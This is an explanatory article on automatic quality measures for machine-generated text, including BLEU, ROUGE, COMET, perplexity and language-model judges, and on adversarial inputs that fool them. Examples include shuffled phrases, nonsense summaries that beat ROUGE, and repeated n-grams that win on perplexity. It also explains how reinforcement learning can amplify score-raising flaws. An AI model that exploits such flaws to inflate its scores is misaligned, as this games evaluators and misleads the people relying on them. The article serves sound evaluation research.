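# Automatic quality measures for machine-generated text and how adversarial input defeats them

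## What an automatic quality measure does and what it means to fool one

An automatic quality measure, or metric, is a procedure that gives a piece of text a score or a verdict without a human reading it. Developers of translation, summarisation and chat systems rely on these measures because careful human evaluation is slow and expensive. They use the scores to compare systems, to pick the best of several outputs and to train language models. Any measure is sometimes wrong, and its errors matter more when a person or a training program is optimising for high scores.

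Much of the vocabulary comes from machine translation, where the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems and quality measures every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the machine translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The Italian sentence is the source, and the English one is the candidate, the text to score. A translator working from scratch might write "We don't speak Italian", which would serve as the reference, a text taken as correct. The candidate is good English and shares two of its four words with the reference, but it gets both the speaker and the language wrong. A measure that checked only grammar would give it a high score, and one that counted shared words would give it 50%.

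### Kinds of measure

A supervised measure is a model trained on human ratings, preferences or other labels of quality. COMET, for example, is a neural network trained on scores that people gave to translations in earlier WMT campaigns. An unsupervised measure uses no such labels. For example, BLEU (2002) counts the short word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference.

Measures also differ in whether they need a reference. A reference-free measure works from the candidate and usually the source, so it can score text even when nobody has written a correct answer to compare it with. This is separate from whether a measure is supervised. COMETKiwi, for example, is a supervised measure that resembles COMET but uses the source instead of a reference.

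What a measure computes is a separate matter, and it does most to determine which bad texts get through. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, sort translation measures into matching, generation and regression. Large language models have since added judging, where the model receives instructions and returns a grade. (Embeddings, in the table, are lists of numbers with which a neural network represents words or texts.)

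| Kind | What it computes | Examples | Trained on quality ratings? | Uses a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Overlap between candidate and reference, in words, characters or embeddings | BLEU, chrF, BERTScore | No | Yes |
| Generation | The probability of the text under a language model | BARTScore | No | Either a reference or the source |
| Regression | A predicted human rating | BLEURT, COMET, COMETKiwi | Yes | BLEURT and COMET do, COMETKiwi does not |
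| Judging | A grade or verdict from a prompted language model | GPT-4.1 with a grading prompt | Sometimes | Optional |

The categories overlap in places. Lavie and colleagues list GPT-4.1 as unsupervised, which is true in that nobody fitted it to translation ratings for the task. Other teams fine-tune a large language model on such ratings, which produces a regression measure built from the same kind of model that is used as a judge.

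### Testing the measure

Meta-evaluation means testing a measure, usually by how well it agrees with people. Human annotators rate the outputs of a set of systems, the measure scores the same outputs, and a statistic compares the two. At WMT25, annotators marked the errors in each translation. For two language pairs, the human score was calculated by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one. For the other fourteen, annotators also set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect").

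*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) defines two levels for the comparison. At the segment level, each translation has its own score, while at the system level, researchers first average each system's scores. The traditional statistic is a correlation coefficient. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the order of the scores.

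Pairwise accuracy is simpler. Take every pair of systems and count the share of pairs in which the measure and the humans put the same system ahead. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, object that this treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. In their soft pairwise accuracy, each pair of systems gets two *p*-values, one from the human ratings and one from the measure. A value near 0 means strong evidence that system *i* beats system *j*, a value near 1 strong evidence of the reverse, and 0.5 means no detectable difference. The pair then earns a credit of

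1 − |*p*(human) − *p*(measure)|

and the final figure is the average credit over all pairs. Suppose the humans clearly favour one system, with *p* = 0.01. A measure that is just as clear earns 1, one that cannot separate the systems (*p* = 0.5) earns 0.51, and one that is confidently wrong (*p* = 0.99) earns 0.02. The change has practical effects. On the English–German data of 2022, plain pairwise accuracy gave 21 measures only 11 distinct scores, and the soft version separated all 21.

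Ties also cause trouble at the segment level, since two translations of a sentence are often equally good. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that the usual variants of Kendall's coefficient handle ties so badly that someone could game them to make a measure look better without improving it. The paper proposes giving credit for correctly predicted ties and adding a calibration step for measures that never produce ties.

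On these statistics, the best measures of 2025 judge systems well but single texts poorly. Lavie and colleagues report a system-level agreement of 0.849 for GPT-4.1 and 0.770 for BLEU. At the segment level, GPT-4.1 falls to 0.489, and the highest agreement is only 0.558, for the embedding-matching measure YiSi-1.

### Why agreement does not carry over to unusual text

An agreement figure is an average over the texts in the sample. If a certain kind of bad text never occurs there, the measure could give that kind the highest score every time without changing the figure. This is a problem if the sample differs from the texts the measure will later have to score, and there are several reasons to think it does.

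The pool of systems is small, and people chose it. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe it as a filtered sample that shifts from year to year and from one language pair to another. They separate adequacy (does the translation convey the meaning?) from fluency (is it natural and grammatical?), and compute how much each varies across the systems:

β = var(adequacy) / (var(adequacy) + var(fluency))

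When β is high, the systems differ mainly in adequacy, so humans rank them mostly by adequacy, and measures sensitive to meaning match that ranking best. A different set of systems would favour different measures. Shayegh and Kazemi reweight the existing systems to reach a chosen β. They don't try to remove the bias, because nobody knows the true distribution of systems.

A few very bad systems can also inflate a measure's correlation with human judgement, because the measure can correlate well over the whole group largely by telling terrible systems from decent ones, which is easy. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) notes that leading measures had correlations as high as 0.9 over a large group of systems, but that the correlation was sometimes negative among the four best systems alone.

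A measure can also agree with human judgments for the wrong reasons. WMT25 included a "sentinel" measure that sees only the candidate, not the source or a reference. It cannot detect that "I don't speak Spanish!" is a mistranslation, yet its system-level agreement was 0.572, above COMETKiwi's 0.526. Presumably fluent systems also tend to be accurate, and the correlation lasts only as long as they are. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) suggests that similar shortcuts may partly explain why learned reference-free measures are fragile in summarisation and dialogue.

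The most direct evidence comes from outputs that went badly wrong without anyone intending it. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if annotators gave it less than 10 out of 100, and tested how well each measure could identify such translations at the most favourable cut-off. English–Serbian had many, because some systems wrote Latin script where the task called for Cyrillic, and the automatic filter before the human evaluation had let these systems through. A second human annotator found the catastrophic translations with an F1 score (which combines the share of them caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 86%. TASER, a judging measure built on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 23% in its reference-free form, although its overall system-level agreement of 0.833 was among the highest. COMETKiwi, near the bottom on agreement, reached 55%. The comparison is rough, since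 it sets detection on one language pair against agreement averaged over fourteen. GPT-4.1 did well on both, with 74% on detection, but good agreement doesn't guarantee good detection.

### Adversarial input and where it comes from

An adversarial input is a text constructed, found by search or produced through training so that its score does not match its quality. Such texts come from stress tests, optimisation and cheating.

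In a stress test, researchers produce bad text on purpose, by hand or with a search program, to find out what a measure will score highly. WMT runs such a test every year. Teams of "breakers" submit examples that target a suspected weakness, the measures' developers score them without further preparation, and the breakers analyse the results. One set from 2025 contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant sentences.

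Developers can optimise a system for a quality measure without intending to deceive anyone. The mildest form is selection, in which the system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A score can also guide decoding, the step in which a system settles on its output. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system scores each candidate against the others and outputs the one with the best average. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use such techniques, and say that the human ranking will replace it.

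Training by score goes further, because it changes the system itself. Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation model's parameters θ to reduce

*R*(θ) = Σ *P*(*ŷ* | *x*; θ) · Δ(*ŷ*, *y*)

Here *x* is a source, *y* is its reference, *ŷ* is a candidate, and Δ is a loss computed from the measure, which is low when the score is high. The sum covers all training pairs and, in principle, all possible translations, but Yan and colleagues used a search that kept 12 candidates at a time. To lower *R*, the model must give more probability to candidates that score well.

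Reinforcement learning, the usual method for today's language models, works in a similar way. The model being trained, called the policy, generates several candidates for a prompt, and the measure scores each one. The training program then changes the policy's parameters to make candidates with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Because the program needs only the score, it can use almost any measure, including one that nobody can differentiate or explain. But it also cannot distinguish a candidate that scored well on merit from one that scored well because of a flaw in the measure. If a meaningless phrase happens to raise the score, it appears in more of the next candidates, and training reinforces it again.

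This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually put as: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A little algebra shows why. Write the score as *S* = *Q* + *E*, quality plus error. If *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, then for each point of *S* gained by selection, quality rises on average by

var(*Q*) / (var(*Q*) + var(*E*))

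and the rest of the gain is error. With equal variances, half the improvement is real. That is the benign case, since the errors stay of the kind that meta-evaluation has already sampled. Training can move the policy to texts unlike anything in the sample, where *E* may be huge and *Q* close to nothing. Quality then stalls or falls while the score climbs, which is over-optimisation, a pattern that researchers have charted most closely for reward models.

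Results from WMT25 suggest that an automatic measure becomes less reliable when translation systems are tuned on it. Some of the competing systems had been tuned on such measures. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Agreement barely changed for chrF, a character-matching measure that developers are unlikely to tune on. Removing systems also changes the pool in other ways, and a few measures lost about 0.09, so tuning may not explain the whole shift. Still, most of the COMET family gained, as one would expect if developers had tuned their systems on it.

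Cheating differs from optimisation in intent, because a cheat knows the measure and deliberately writes text to score well on it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) caution in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that some of their stress tests could be used this way, for example copying the source into the output or submitting a sentence which asserts that the summary is good. The measure would give the same string the same score whether it came from a researcher, a training run or a cheat.

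### Bad text scored high, good text scored low

A false positive is a bad text that the measure accepts, as when "I don't speak Spanish!" gets a passing grade. A false negative is a good text that the measure rejects. For example, "Italian isn't a language we speak" translates the source correctly, but a measure that strictly counts the words it shares with "We don't speak Italian" would mark it down.

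Poor references make false negatives more likely, since a candidate can score lower for being better than the reference. Professional references are not always the best text available. In the human ranking for English–Russian at WMT25, the reference placed between 9th and 11th of 19. Lavie and colleagues found that the system-level agreement of five matching measures was 0.14 to 0.16 lower on language pairs with weak references than on pairs where the reference ranked first.

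Optimisation and cheating mostly exploit false positives. False negatives do less noticeable damage by penalising honest systems and, in training, pushing the policy away from good answers that take an unexpected form.

### The stress-test protocol of He and colleagues

Meta-evaluation needs human ratings, which are scarce for strange texts. He and colleagues avoid this need by making texts whose order of quality is known in advance. For translation, they start from sources that two people have translated independently. One person's translations are treated as the candidates and form the gold set, while the other's serve as references. The measure scores the gold set to give a base score.

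The researchers then damage the gold set in one particular way, for instance by cutting off the end of each text, and leave the sources and references alone. The measure scores the damaged set. In slides for a talk on the work, He, Zhang and colleagues reduce the test to one inequality:

Score(damaged set) < Score(gold set)

If it doesn't hold, the measure fails. A stricter version increases the damage in steps. A text missing 20% of its words, for example, should score below one missing 10%. To compare amounts across kinds of damage, He and colleagues divide the number of edits between the damaged and original texts by the original's length, then average over the set. The measure fails if its score does not fall steadily as this ratio grows. They use the same design for summarisation, with 100 news articles that each have ten extra human summaries as references, and for open-ended writing,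 with paragraphs from Wikipedia.

He and colleagues assume that human translations should score high because they are less likely than machine output to contain errors. But to pass a test, a measure only has to score the damaged set below the undamaged one. This is an easy requirement, so a failure is hard to excuse. A pass is weaker evidence, because most measures are compared on average scores, and a measure can order the two sets correctly while getting many individual texts wrong. He and colleagues add that their errors are synthetic, that they tested only English text, and that a measure that passes every test may still have blind spots they didn't think to look for.

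## Measures that count words shared with a reference

The best-known matching measures are BLEU, which researchers at IBM developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin developed for summarisation. Both count *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words ("risk of" is a 2-gram, or bigram). Neither measure needs a neural network, and anyone can check a score by hand.

### BLEU

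BLEU begins with precision, the share of the candidate's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat. Take the reference "the drug does not reduce the risk of stroke". A candidate that consists of "the" eight times would get 8/8, because each of its words occurs in the reference. BLEU prevents this by clipping the counts: an *n*-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, so the candidate gets only 2/8. For each length *n*,

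*p*ₙ = (matching *n*-grams, after clipping) / (all *n*-grams in the candidate)

The score is the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

Here *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* the length of the reference. Every *n*-gram in the fragment "the risk of stroke" occurs in the reference, so without the penalty it would score a perfect 1 instead of 0.29. The usual remedy for incomplete answers is recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, but recall is awkward when there are several references. One may have "drug" and another "medicine", and a good translation uses only one of them.

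BLEU's developers meant it for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, and applies the brevity penalty once, to the total length. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of ten English speakers in an early test on Chinese–English translation, described in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. But the test compared only three machine systems and two human translators, so much of that agreement may come from the gap between machines and humans. On French and Spanish sources, single words predicted adequacy best, while longer *n*-grams predicted fluency better.

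### ROUGE, chrF and METEOR

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, switched from precision to recall, since a summary should cover what the reference covers:

ROUGE-N = (matching *n*-grams) / (all *n*-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. Recall alone favours long candidates, which matters little when all the summaries are about the same length, as they were in the evaluations Lin used. Researchers now often report an F-measure, which combines recall with precision.

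ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. With *r* words in the reference and *c* in the candidate,

*R* = LCS / *r*, *P* = LCS / *c*, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)*RP* / (*R* + β²*P*)

where β = 1 weights recall and precision equally and a very large β leaves only recall. Lin gives the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each shares one bigram with the reference, so ROUGE-2 is the same for both. With β = 1, ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the candidate with the right meaning and 0.5 to the reversed one.

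chrF applies the same idea to characters. It counts character sequences, usually up to six characters long, and combines precision and recall with more weight on recall. "Reduces" then gets most of the credit for "reduce", which helps with languages that have many word endings. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and bigrams. METEOR matches single words, but it also accepts another form of the same word, a synonym or a listed paraphrase.

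### A missing "not" and a correct paraphrase

Suppose a system outputs "the drug does reduce the risk of stroke", which leaves out "not" and so states the opposite of the reference. All eight of its words occur in the reference, so *p*₁ = 8/8. Of its seven bigrams, only "does reduce" is new, so *p*₂ = 6/7. Two of the six trigrams and three of the five 4-grams span the place where "not" used to be, which gives *p*₃ = 4/6 and *p*₄ = 2/5. The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88, and

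BLEU = 0.88 × (1 × 0.857 × 0.667 × 0.4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.61

This is how it compares with other candidates (the ROUGE scores are recall):

| Candidate | Quality | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug does reduce the risk of stroke | Opposite meaning | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| the drug does not reduce risk of stroke | Correct | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| reduce the risk of stroke the drug does | Garbled | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
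| the medicine fails to lower stroke risk | Correct | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 |
| bananas are a good source of potassium | Unrelated | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Leaving out "not" lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out the second "the", because these measures give every word the same weight. The correct paraphrase gets a BLEU of 0, since it shares no bigram with the reference and a geometric mean is 0 if any of its terms is 0. Most software avoids such zeros on single sentences by smoothing, which means adding a little to the counts. If we add 1 to the numerator and denominator of each precision from *p*₂ to *p*₄, the paraphrase gets 0.16 and the sentence about bananas gets 0.12, so smoothing hardly separates a right answer from an irrelevant one. The sentence with the opposite meaning still scores highest, at 0.66.

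chrF and METEOR don't solve the problem of negation either, since a candidate without "not" still matches almost everything else. METEOR could give the paraphrase some credit, for instance by matching "medicine" with "drug" if its synonym list pairs them.

More references would also help if one of them used the paraphrase's words, since a single reference gives only one acceptable wording. Papineni and colleagues also tested a measure that checks only whether the names of people, places and organisations match the reference. Even on names, human translators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time for French and Spanish, and about 60% for Arabic and Chinese.

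### Reordered phrases with the same BLEU

The garbled candidate in the table has the same BLEU score as the first one because it contains the same two phrases, "the drug does" and "reduce the risk of stroke", in the opposite order. Every matching *n*-gram lies inside one of the phrases, so swapping them doesn't change the score.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, turned this into a general argument. Cut a candidate wherever two neighbouring words don't form a bigram found in a reference. If the candidate has *k* words and *b* matching bigrams, this leaves *k* − *b* blocks, and they can go in any of

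(*k* − *b*)!

orders without lowering the score. The example above has eight words and six matching bigrams, so there are 2! = 2 orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues took a real translation about a prisoner on his way to a plane, which had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching bigrams. It has 8! = 40,320 orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some sentences from the same evaluation the number exceeded 10⁷³.

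Replacing words, like shuffling them, can produce such variants. Any word that matches nothing in the references can be swapped for another without lowering the score, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken". Nonsense built from *n*-grams in different references can also have as many matches as the real translation. People would not rate all these variants equally, so an equal or even higher BLEU score does not guarantee an equal or better translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues add that METEOR and similar measures may have the same weakness to some degree.

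Translation systems don't normally shuffle their phrases, but Callison-Burch and colleagues also found failures in practice. In a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had edited it, so its wording was unlike that of the automatic systems. Across seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in human adequacy scores, compared with 87% when the edited entry was left out. In one sentence, the edited entry had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", which is correct but matches nothing. The entry that came second on BLEU had more matching words in that sentence but did not convey the boycott. The judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, and gave the edited entry 5 and 4.

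Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of a similar design, but not for comparing systems that work very differently.

### Non-summaries that score well on ROUGE

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a program to produce bad summaries that score highly. They tested it on 11,490 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary that the program could not see. Its outputs combined broken fragments of the article with a string of meaningless symbols. One output contained "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The." The symbols were meant to raise BERTScore, which compares embeddings, and did not raise ROUGE.

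Mu and Lim compared two versions of the program with six well-known summarisers from the previous five years. These are the results for the version with the higher ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Best real summariser | Non-summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 46.67 | 48.18 |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.15 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L | 43.54 | 45.35 |
| METEOR | 41.2 | 40.6 |

The non-summaries beat every real system on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and came second on METEOR. Three of the six real systems scored higher on ROUGE-2, presumably because broken fragments contain fewer correct bigrams. These scores are averages over the whole test set, so the usual defence of ROUGE, that errors on single texts cancel out across many, doesn't apply.

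Summarisation makes this kind of cheating easier because about three quarters of the words in the reference summaries also occur in the articles, so a system can find most of the right words without understanding the text. Translation makes it harder because the source is in another language, and producing most of the reference's words in the right order is close to doing the translation.

Mu and Lim suggest checking the grammar of a text before scoring it. On 100 articles, a grammar-correction tool rated the non-summaries worse than every real system's summaries. A second check, which compared grammatical relations in the candidate and the reference, rated them above the summaries of two real systems. Neither check would stop a fluent but false summary, such as one that leaves out "not".

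### The case for keeping them

The main advantage of matching measures is transparency. If BLEU scores one translation higher than another, a reader can list the *n*-grams responsible. The measures are also fast, and they give the same score each time if the software splits the text into words the same way.

These measures also give low scores to text unrelated to the reference. The bananas sentence scored 0 on BLEU and 0.11 on ROUGE-1, entirely because of the shared word "of". In Mu and Lim's example, a single full stop scored 0 on ROUGE and METEOR but had a higher BERTScore than a good summary. For the same reason, ROUGE can expose some worthless responses that fool a language-model judge. Truncated text also loses points through BLEU's brevity penalty and ROUGE's recall, whereas He and colleagues found that BERTScore can fail to penalize truncation.

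A high score is weak evidence that a text is good, because much bad text can also share the reference's words. A very low score is better evidence that something is wrong, but only when the task leaves little choice of wording.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BLEU and ROUGE heavily. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers, and ROUGE and BERTScore dominate in summarisation. The share of all papers that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but researchers mostly added newer measures and kept the old ones. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and attribute part of it to datasets that come with one reference per item, which makes counting overlap the easy choice.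 They recommend reporting word-overlap measures as secondary results for open-ended text and not using them to support claims about logic or factual consistency.

These measures are also common in medicine, where a missing "not" could do harm. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 studies and found ROUGE in 74 and BLEU in 60. Some of the studies used one of these two as their only automatic measure.

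Sometimes these measures are the best option available. For the preliminary ranking at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used trained measures and language-model judges for most languages, but used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai. Nobody had shown that the newer measures were reliable for these two languages, and good human references were available. They still warn that chrF++, like BLEU, has often correlated poorly with human judgement.

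A more surprising use of BLEU is as a training reward. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested how often BLEU picks the same winner as users who compared two chatbot responses. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses) and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. Agreement depended on good references, falling to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

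Chang and colleagues then trained three language models by reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward. The best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 34.3 to 44.6 averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 when the reward model supplied the reward. Human evaluators rated models trained with either reward about equally. This suggests that training on BLEU need not produce nonsense. One likely reason is that each prompt has its own reference, so no single trick phrase can score well on every prompt. But training made only one pass over 5,000 prompts, and longer training might expose more of the flaws that Callison-Burch and colleagues described.

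Models already show signs of adapting to the particular measure they are trained on. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model to answer questions, using BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE as the reward. The paper reports that training on a measure gave the best result on that measure, usually at the expense of the others. BLEU gave the best average, but the average was over the same kind of word-matching scores, so it doesn't show whether the answers were better.

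## Measures that score text by its probability under a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Some quality measures use this number directly, on the theory that a model trained on a lot of human writing will give good text a higher probability than garbled text. The simplest measure needs no reference or source text.

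### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of *n* tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The drug reduces pain" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it. The natural logarithms are −2.30, −4.61, −1.61 and −0.69. Their average is −2.30, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10. A model that picks from ten equally likely tokens at every step has the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, though researchers often flip the sign so that higher is better, as with other measures.

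Suppose "increases", with a probability of 0.1, replaces "reduces". This reverses the claim but raises the perplexity only to 11.9. If the text instead ends in "neuralgia", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity jumps to 47, because perplexity penalises rare words even when the sentence is true.

Masked-model perplexity uses a model such as RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. The program hides each token in turn, records the probability the model gives it, and puts these probabilities into the usual perplexity formula. The values are usually much lower than ordinary perplexity, partly because the model also uses the words after the token. In tests by He and colleagues, Wikipedia paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6 under OpenAI's GPT-2 large (2019) and 3.0 under RoBERTa.

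### BARTScore and GPTScore

Perplexity ignores the source, so a fluent summary of the wrong article can do well. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, proposed using the probability of one text given another. Their measure relies on BART, a model that reads one text and writes a second:

BARTScore = Σ ωₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Here *x* is the text BART reads, *y* is the text whose probability it computes, and ωₜ is a weight for each token. Yuan and colleagues tried several weightings, and none did better than equal weights. In practice the score is an average per token, so a BARTScore of −2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10. The choice of *x* and *y* gives the measure its different forms:

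| Form | BART reads | BART computes the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Source | Candidate |
| Precision | Reference | Candidate |
| Recall | Candidate | Reference |

An F score averages precision and recall.

BARTScore beat the best existing measures in 16 of 22 test settings. One test had 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary. A version fine-tuned on news summaries picked the correct summary 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people. But on XSUM, a dataset with very short summaries, its correlation with human judgements of factual accuracy was only 0.18.

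Yuan and colleagues also found that BARTScore was worse at ranking summarisers that copy sentences from the article than summarisers that write their own. Copied text scores well because the source makes its own words highly predictable. When He and colleagues submitted the whole article as its own summary, it scored −0.37 on the faithfulness form, against −1.38 for human summaries. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them reversed the order, but a sum favours summaries that are too short. The recall form can detect a truncated summary, because missing content makes the reference harder to predict, but one version of it failed to penalise sentences in the wrong order.

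Short prompts can change the scores. Adding the words "such as" to German–English translations raised BARTScore's agreement with human judgments from 0.205 to 0.238 (Kendall's coefficient). Yuan and colleagues found that nearly all the prompts they tried helped with comparing content, but only a few helped with assessing factual accuracy.

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) puts full instructions in the prompt. To score a summary's fluency, the program gives the model the article and an instruction to write "a fluent and grammatical summary", then computes the log-probability of the candidate summary as the continuation. Scoring another aspect only requires changing the instruction. Unlike a language-model judge, which writes a grade, the model writes nothing. Fu and colleagues tested 19 models on 22 aspects of quality, and the instructions often made the scores more reliable. But a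 version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse than an earlier version in most settings, so a model that follows instructions better isn't necessarily a better scorer.

### Why probable text need not be good

A text made only of predictable words doesn't resemble human writing, which mixes predictable words with surprising ones. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

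Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, compared human ratings of text with its probability under a language model. They used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue the openings of real texts by 30 tokens, and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations with widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58, a perplexity of about 7 for 30 tokens, and fell as it increased further. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

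One opening was a complaint about a phone menu that ends "you can still get a live". These are three of its continuations, with perplexities calculated from the log-probabilities:

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names and stray letters | −229 | 2,100 |
| "message or call on line, so I suppose they are just using that …" | −86 | 18 |
| "link to a phone number here", then the opening again | −23 | 2.2 |

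The turning point is approximate, because each point on the curve averages only five texts from one model. But fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were probable enough to fall beyond it. A meta-evaluation on ordinary samples would therefore mostly cover the range where quality rises with probability, while a program searching for low perplexity would move toward texts beyond the turning point.

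A similar problem arises when researchers score a whole collection of generated texts. This is standard for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel and for which the probability of their own output is hard to compute. Researchers generate a set of texts and report its perplexity under a separate scorer, usually GPT-2 large. As Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain, the result has two parts:

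log PPL = (*H*(*G*) + KL(*G* ‖ *R*)) / *L*

*G* is the distribution of the generator's texts, *R* is the scorer's distribution and *L* is the length. *H*(*G*) is the entropy of *G*, which is high when the texts vary a lot, and KL measures how far *G* departs from *R*. A generator can lower its perplexity by resembling the scorer more closely or by producing less varied text, and the score does not show which of these happened. A generator that outputs the scorer's single most probable text every time gets the lowest possible perplexity, lower than that of a generator that reproduces the scorer's distribution exactly.

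Averaging over tokens also hides isolated errors. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum of negative log-probabilities, but raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token text by only 1.4%. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a large class of language models asked to copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model copies one arbitrarily long string with certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy approaches zero as they get longer. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed this trend, with some noise, on strings of zeros that end in a single 1. Their paper is about choosing between models, but the same arithmetic applies to scoring texts, so a missing "not" in a long report would hardly affect its perplexity.

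### Random phrases and repeated endings

He and colleagues tested whether perplexity would accept text that is locally probable but makes no sense. They collected the commonest 4-grams in a set of Wikipedia articles, picked from them at random, and joined them into strings of 256 tokens. One string contains "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". These are the scores with the sign flipped, so that higher is better:

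| Text | GPT-2 large | RoBERTa | Share of repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paragraphs | −25.6 | −3.0 | 0.02 |
| Random strings of the 10 commonest 4-grams | −4.5 | −1.1 | 0.54 |
| Random strings of the 50 commonest | −11.6 | −2.5 | 0.20 |
| Random strings of the 100 commonest | −18.2 | −4.0 | 0.12 |

GPT-2 gave all three kinds of nonsense a better score than the human text, and RoBERTa did so for two of them. He and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on the last few words. When they plotted the probability of each token, it was low at the start of a phrase and high at the end. After "in the middle", the word "of" is almost certain, whatever came before. Each phrase therefore has one or two improbable tokens followed by very probable ones, which gives the text a good average score.

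Part of the result for the ten most common phrases must come from repetition, since each phrase appears about six times in a string. Strings built from 100 phrases repeat much less, but GPT-2 still scored them above human text. It did give a slightly lower score (−27.4) to strings of the 100 most common 3-grams, which have fewer predictable endings.

He et al. found no such problem in similar tests of measures for translation and summarisation. They suggest that random phrases fit the source or reference too poorly to cause it.

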